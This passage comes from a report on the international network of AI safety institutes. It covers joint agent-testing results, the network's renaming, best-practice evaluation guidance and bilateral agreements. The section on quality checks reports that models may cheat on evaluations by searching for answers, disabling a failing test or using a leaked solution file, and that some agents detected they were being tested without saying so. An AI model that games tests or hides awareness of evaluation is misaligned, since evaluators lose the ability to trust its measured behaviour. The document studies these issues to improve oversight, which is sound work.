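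The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any of these settings. In one set of runs, Model E solved 67.5% of the Intercode puzzles but only 10.5% of the Cybench ones, and Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. Doubling the token limit barely helped. Model E reached its limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it used the extra tokens to repeat itself. Model F tended to stop early.

Taking away a tool made less difference than expected, because the models found ways around it. Without their Python tool, they ran Python from the command line. This was inefficient, and Model F used about 120 times as many tokens on Intercode.

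Faults in the test environment were more serious. A keyword search found signs of them in 13% of Model E's failed attempts on Intercode and 40% of Model F's. In one puzzle, four out of ten attempts failed because the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py". A stronger model might have worked around such problems, but the scores probably understate what these two models could do.

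Seah and colleagues contradict themselves about the effect of temperature. In their detailed analysis, Model E gets worse as the temperature rises and Model F is largely unaffected, but they swap the two models in their list of key findings, and UK AISI repeats the swapped version. The detailed analysis is more convincing because it includes a 39% fall in Model E's average Intercode score between the lowest and highest settings.

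The testers recommended trying out settings on a few tasks before a full test, putting the token limit beyond the point where more tokens help, and checking that every task can be completed.

### American participation

The United States co-led the pilot, but the full reports on the two later exercises do not list it as a participant. Both name nine participants: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Neither explains the American absence. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise*, which announced the results, nevertheless referred to ten participating countries.

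The United States contributed to both exercises in some way. The February 2025 summary credits it with input and analysis on the cybersecurity half, which the full report leaves out. In July, the testers used a version of Cybench that US CAISI had written, according to a footnote in the full report. It is unclear whether American staff did more than supply the code.

### Lessons in method

The institutes said each time that they were mainly testing their methods. In February 2025 they warned readers not to treat the results as a verdict on whether a model was safe to release. In July they explained that agent testing was too new for the scores to be the main point. The small samples, faulty tasks and disagreements between judges are good reasons for this caution. It was also convenient for governments, because it let them work together without criticising a company's product.

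The models are also old, so their scores are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. Those named in the first two exercises date from 2024, and the anonymous ones were available by July 2025. Some of the practical advice may be outdated too, since a stronger agent might make good use of tokens that Model E wasted. The advice to read transcripts and check for broken tasks should stay useful for longer.

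The Network does not appear to have announced a fourth exercise. In its account of the July 2026 meeting in Seoul, the AI Security Institute mentions plans for more guidance, particularly on agents, but no new joint test.

Two members have continued joint testing on a smaller scale. In June 2026, the Korean and Singaporean institutes together published a test of whether agents leak data during ordinary work, when no attacker is trying to trick them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) used realistic scenarios but only twelve tasks, in areas such as customer service and office work. Singapore AISI reports that agents sometimes completed a task correctly but mishandled the data.

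## The new name, the UK as coordinator and the work since 2025

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, ten months before the Network made a similar change. In June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans, at President Trump's direction, to turn US AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2025). The centre stayed inside NIST.

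Lutnick also gave the American institute a new mandate, described in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. US CAISI was to write security guidelines, help industry develop voluntary standards and look for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also had to assess international competition in AI and the adoption of foreign systems. The centre therefore still tested for some of the most serious kinds of misuse, but now also did openly competitive work. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, includes a comment welcoming the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

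### Vancouver, July 2025

The Network met in Vancouver that July, alongside a large machine-learning conference. Myuhng-Joo Kim, the head of the South Korean institute, described the talks to the news service MLex (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). He said that, following the British and American changes, members discussed renaming the Network, but some objected and the old name stayed. They agreed to keep working together even though their governments' approaches were diverging. Kim expected the UK to take over leadership from the United States after November.

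The objectors' identities are not public. Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea had an obvious interest in keeping the word "safety", since all four had institutes with it in their names, but that does not prove that any of them objected. The hosts' own account is brief. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the Canadian minister, says that the meeting took decisions on the Network's priorities, governance and collaborations, but does not list them.

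For the meeting, Australia and Canada led a research agenda on AI-generated content that continued work begun in San Francisco. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025) identifies three dangers: harmful material, fraud, and a loss of trust and personal autonomy. It calls for research on building safeguards into models, on techniques that show when content is AI-generated, and on what happens as such content spreads.

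The agenda was meant to guide the members' own plans and to attract outside researchers and funders, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content*. Canada has since funded research on synthetic content. In November 2025 it started a project on AI-generated material in the justice system, and its National Research Council has worked on detecting deepfakes. These are national projects, so they are only indirect evidence of the agenda's influence.

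### San Diego, December 2025

Members settled on the new name in San Diego in the first week of December 2025. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reported the change on 8 December, based on a draft document that presented it as a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. The UK government confirmed it the next day in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The Network published its conclusions from San Diego in February 2026, which some websites wrongly give as the date of the name change.

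The British and American governments explained the Network's value in very different terms:

| | UK government, 9 December 2025 | NIST, 13 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific aim | Help measurement keep pace with AI | Strengthen the science behind evaluations |
| Wider aim | Public trust, leading to adoption, jobs and new business | Innovation, American values and countering authoritarian influence |
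| Own role | Coordinator, supporting partners | Founder and host in San Diego, advocating US interests |

The British announcement explained the new name, while NIST explained why US CAISI took part. The British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said the Network's mission was to "make trust the foundation of progress". The British announcement used "safety" only in the Network's old name, and NIST did not use the word.

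The two sets of reasons are compatible as long as members are only agreeing on how to run a good test. They could clash if a member wanted to use the shared methods to regulate American companies, whose interests US CAISI defends.

The UK became "Network Coordinator", whereas US AISI had been "chair". Neither government has said whether the coordinator's powers differ from the chair's. In practice, UK AISI took on the job of turning the members' discussions into written guidance.

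### Agreement on how to test

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) reports eight areas of agreement. Members agreed that an evaluation needs a clear objective, transparent and repeatable methods, and checks on its quality. Evaluators should match the conditions of a test to its purpose, take steps to make the results valid, and consider different languages and cultures. Their reports should describe each evaluation separately and explain the main findings in terms non-specialists can follow.

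A test's purpose determines how much elicitation it needs. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help a hacker should look for its best performance, since a determined hacker will try many prompts. A company choosing a customer-service model may care more about how it handles ordinary requests. The Network's first joint test had already shown how much a careful prompt can raise a score.

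Too much elicitation can also mislead. If an evaluator keeps rewriting a prompt until the score goes up, the prompt may suit only those particular questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), the guidance that followed in July, therefore recommends splitting a benchmark into separate sets:

- two to five questions for trying things out by hand
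- about 70 to 80% of the questions for adjusting prompts and settings
- about 20 to 30% for the final score, which the evaluator does not look at until the adjustments are finished

These proportions are rules of thumb, and they can make the final score imprecise when the benchmark is small. A benchmark of 100 questions would leave only about 25 for the final score. If a model got 80% of those right, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way. An evaluator with a large benchmark can set aside a smaller share for adjustments.

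A test has construct validity if it measures what the evaluator says it measures, and external validity if the results hold outside the test. Statistical uncertainty also matters. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for the luck of which questions were chosen, runs from 74% to 89%, so another model with 87 correct answers may not be better. If both models answered the same questions, comparing them question by question would be a more sensitive test than checking whether their intervals overlap.

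The agreement on quality checks is partly a response to models that cheat. The guidance warns that a model may search for the answers online, disable a test it is failing or find a solution file left in the test environment. Models that detect a test, as some agents did in the July 2025 exercise, do not always mention it in their output. Evaluators should read transcripts, cut off internet access where the task does not need it, and use other AI models to search for cheating in large sets of results. The guidance recommends a joint paper by UK AISI and US CAISI on analysing transcripts.

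### From India to Seoul

Members planned to meet again at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 to compare experience, try their methods on real uses and agree priorities. They do not appear to have published an account of that meeting. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) describes a public panel on 20 February, which was not a Network meeting, although two members were represented. Adam Beaumont, then interim director of UK AISI, and Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, discussed a scientific report on AI safety with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who pointed to the rapid rise of autonomous agents as a change since the previous year.

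The Network met with companies and civil society groups in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first best-practice guidance. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test AI models they did not develop. It covers existing automated tests, from choosing a benchmark to finding faults in the results. Australia contributed through its new AI Safety Institute, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

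Much of the guidance builds on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2, on which US CAISI had invited public comments until the end of March. NIST had said in February that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of US CAISI's own efforts. Although the UK was coordinating the Network, the United States had supplied a good part of the technical foundation, which is probably the most concrete way American officials have advanced their interests through the Network. European influence shows in a footnote on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires evaluations to show validity and reproducibility. A voluntary method from the Network could therefore help an evaluator meet that requirement.

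### Testing a model or a whole system

In February, members could not settle whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what to prioritise on a limited budget, how much to disclose, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems as well as models. Individual members then wrote papers on some of these questions for the Seoul meeting.

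The question about systems is especially hard. A system is built around a model and may also include company documents, filters, tools and a memory of earlier conversations. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) shows how the risks change when a model is part of a system. A model alone might invent a historical fact. In a customer-service chatbot, the same weakness could produce a false refund policy, and an agent with access to payments could send the wrong refund. A good score on a general benchmark would not rule out any of these failures.

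Singapore's approach is to test the system much as its users will encounter it, with the same tools and filters but isolated from live services. The test data should reflect the system's real work, which for medical documentation means summaries of meetings between clinicians and patients rather than multiple-choice questions. Evaluators should examine both the result and the steps that led to it. The right measure depends on the system's design. An agent with a fixed procedure should call its tools in the right order, but a more independent one should not be marked down for reaching the goal by another route.

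There is also no universal pass mark. Singapore suggests deciding which failures are unacceptable no matter how well the system does otherwise, and fixing and retesting any that occur. For other failures, an evaluator can compare the system with its previous version, similar products or people doing the same job.

This approach helps a company decide whether to release a product, but it makes international comparison harder. The more closely a test matches one hospital's system, the less its score applies to a hospital elsewhere. The Singaporean institute acknowledges the problem and calls for shared reporting standards and sector-specific benchmarks, but neither exists yet in a form that would solve it.

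The Canadian paper, on disclosure, recommends openness by default but would withhold methods for defeating safeguards, data that could help someone make a weapon, and some test questions, whose answers models may otherwise learn in training. It distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies and developers, and names the Network's members as possible recipients of sensitive results. This is still only a proposal, but it goes further than the think tanks' 2024 advice to begin with safer material. The French paper, as the AI Security Institute summarises it, advises evaluators with little money to start from the decision their results will inform, run light tests first, and run more thorough ones only if those reveal something. The Canadian paper also mentions a contribution from the EU AI Office's safety unit, apparently on choosing which risks to test for.

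### Has the Network turned away from safety?

The new name invites the criticism that governments have lost interest in safety and are now using the Network to promote AI. Hersey and Yoo's headline called the Network the "latest" body to drop the word "safety", but it is hard to find a named expert or official who makes the full criticism publicly. The reply is that the technical work continues. Kim made a similar point after Vancouver, and the British government announced in December that members would "re-double" their focus on the science of evaluation.

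The reply is correct as far as it goes, because the members produced more detailed technical advice in 2026 than they had in 2024. But the subject of the joint publications has shifted. In 2024, members wrote about assessing risks and acting on the results. The 2026 guidance is mainly about measuring capabilities, and it presents this as a way to support "trusted adoption". It excludes several kinds of test that bear directly on danger:

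- red-team tests
- tests of AI agents
- tests of propensity, or how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- uplift studies, which measure whether AI makes people better at a task than, for example, an internet search would

The members left these out because new evaluators will probably begin with automated tests, and the Network may cover other kinds later. It has already chosen agents as a focus for its next guidance. The open question about theories of harm is stronger evidence of a shift. In 2024, members agreed that a risk assessment should connect test results to real-world harm. By 2026, they were unsure whether evaluators should always do this, partly because many evaluations, such as those using public benchmarks, do not measure risk.

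Still, better measurement also serves safety. The advice on cheating and on models that detect a test would help anyone investigating a dangerous model, and the guidance gives misuse in cyberattacks as an example of a reason to test. Several members have also kept the older language in their own countries. The Canadian AI Safety Institute still describes its goal as advancing the science of AI safety, including work on systems that may "hinder human oversight", and its website used the Network's old name as late as July 2026. Australia opened an institute with "safety" in its name after the Network had dropped the word.

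The critics are therefore right about the Network's joint publications, but not about its members' work as a whole. Individual institutes, or pairs of them, now do more of the work on specific dangers.

### Agreements between two countries

Australia and Canada signed a memorandum of understanding before the Australian institute opened. They agreed to exchange information on risks and tests, do joint research on reducing risks and support common guidelines. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources presented the memorandum as a continuation of the two countries' work on AI-generated content. The department's photograph shows Samir Chhabra, a director-general in the Canadian industry department, and Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary in the Australian one, which suggests they may handle the relationship.

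The UK and Australia followed with an agreement on 25 May 2026. Their institutes will exchange findings on the most capable models, including how attackers and defenders could use them in cyberspace, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The agreement also allows for staff exchanges, which could help everyday cooperation more than another statement of principles would, because testers who have worked at the other institute know whom to ask and how its software works.

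Canada and South Korea signed a memorandum on 8 July, around the time of the Seoul meeting. It provides for regular consultations and joint work on measurement methods and AI-generated content. In PR Newswire's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026), Kim described his institute as a "sherpa" rather than a regulator. Canada had also agreed a partnership with UK AISI in July 2025 to fund research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Unusually, the Canadian government attached a sum of money, $1 million, to that agreement.

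The United States is not a party to these newer memorandums, but it still works with individual partners. Its agreement with the UK dates from 2024, and NIST lists a joint exercise by UK AISI and US CAISI in its 2026 news. The two institutes also wrote a joint paper on test records.

Agreements like these let two governments share material that they might not want to send to all ten, and a pair can start a project without waiting for the rest. The recent test of data leaks by South Korea and Singapore is an example. These agreements also help the Network, because a method that works for two institutes can become a proposal to the whole group. But members with few partnerships, such as Kenya, could miss the most useful exchanges.

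### Developments since August 2026

US CAISI took its current name, which ends in "Super Intelligence", in the autumn. An executive order had told the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Trump announced the task force after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. NIST updated its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, and the centre probably took its new name at about the same time.

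The centre's tasks are much the same as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". According to NIST, they include ensuring American "dominance" of international standards, an awkward aim for a member of a group that writes standards by consensus. The centre is also working on subjects that the Network's guidance left out. It has published a draft on measuring uplift, open for comment until 22 February 2027, and advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing. An American draft became the basis for the Network's first guidance, so these documents may indicate what the next guidance will cover.

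Demand for such guidance may grow outside government. In August, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) described a discussion in which participants generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the AI safety institutes. It also noted China's ambition to build alternative international institutions, which could limit how far the Network's methods spread.

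UK AISI described its coordinating role as being for 2026. The members do not appear to have announced a coordinator for 2027.
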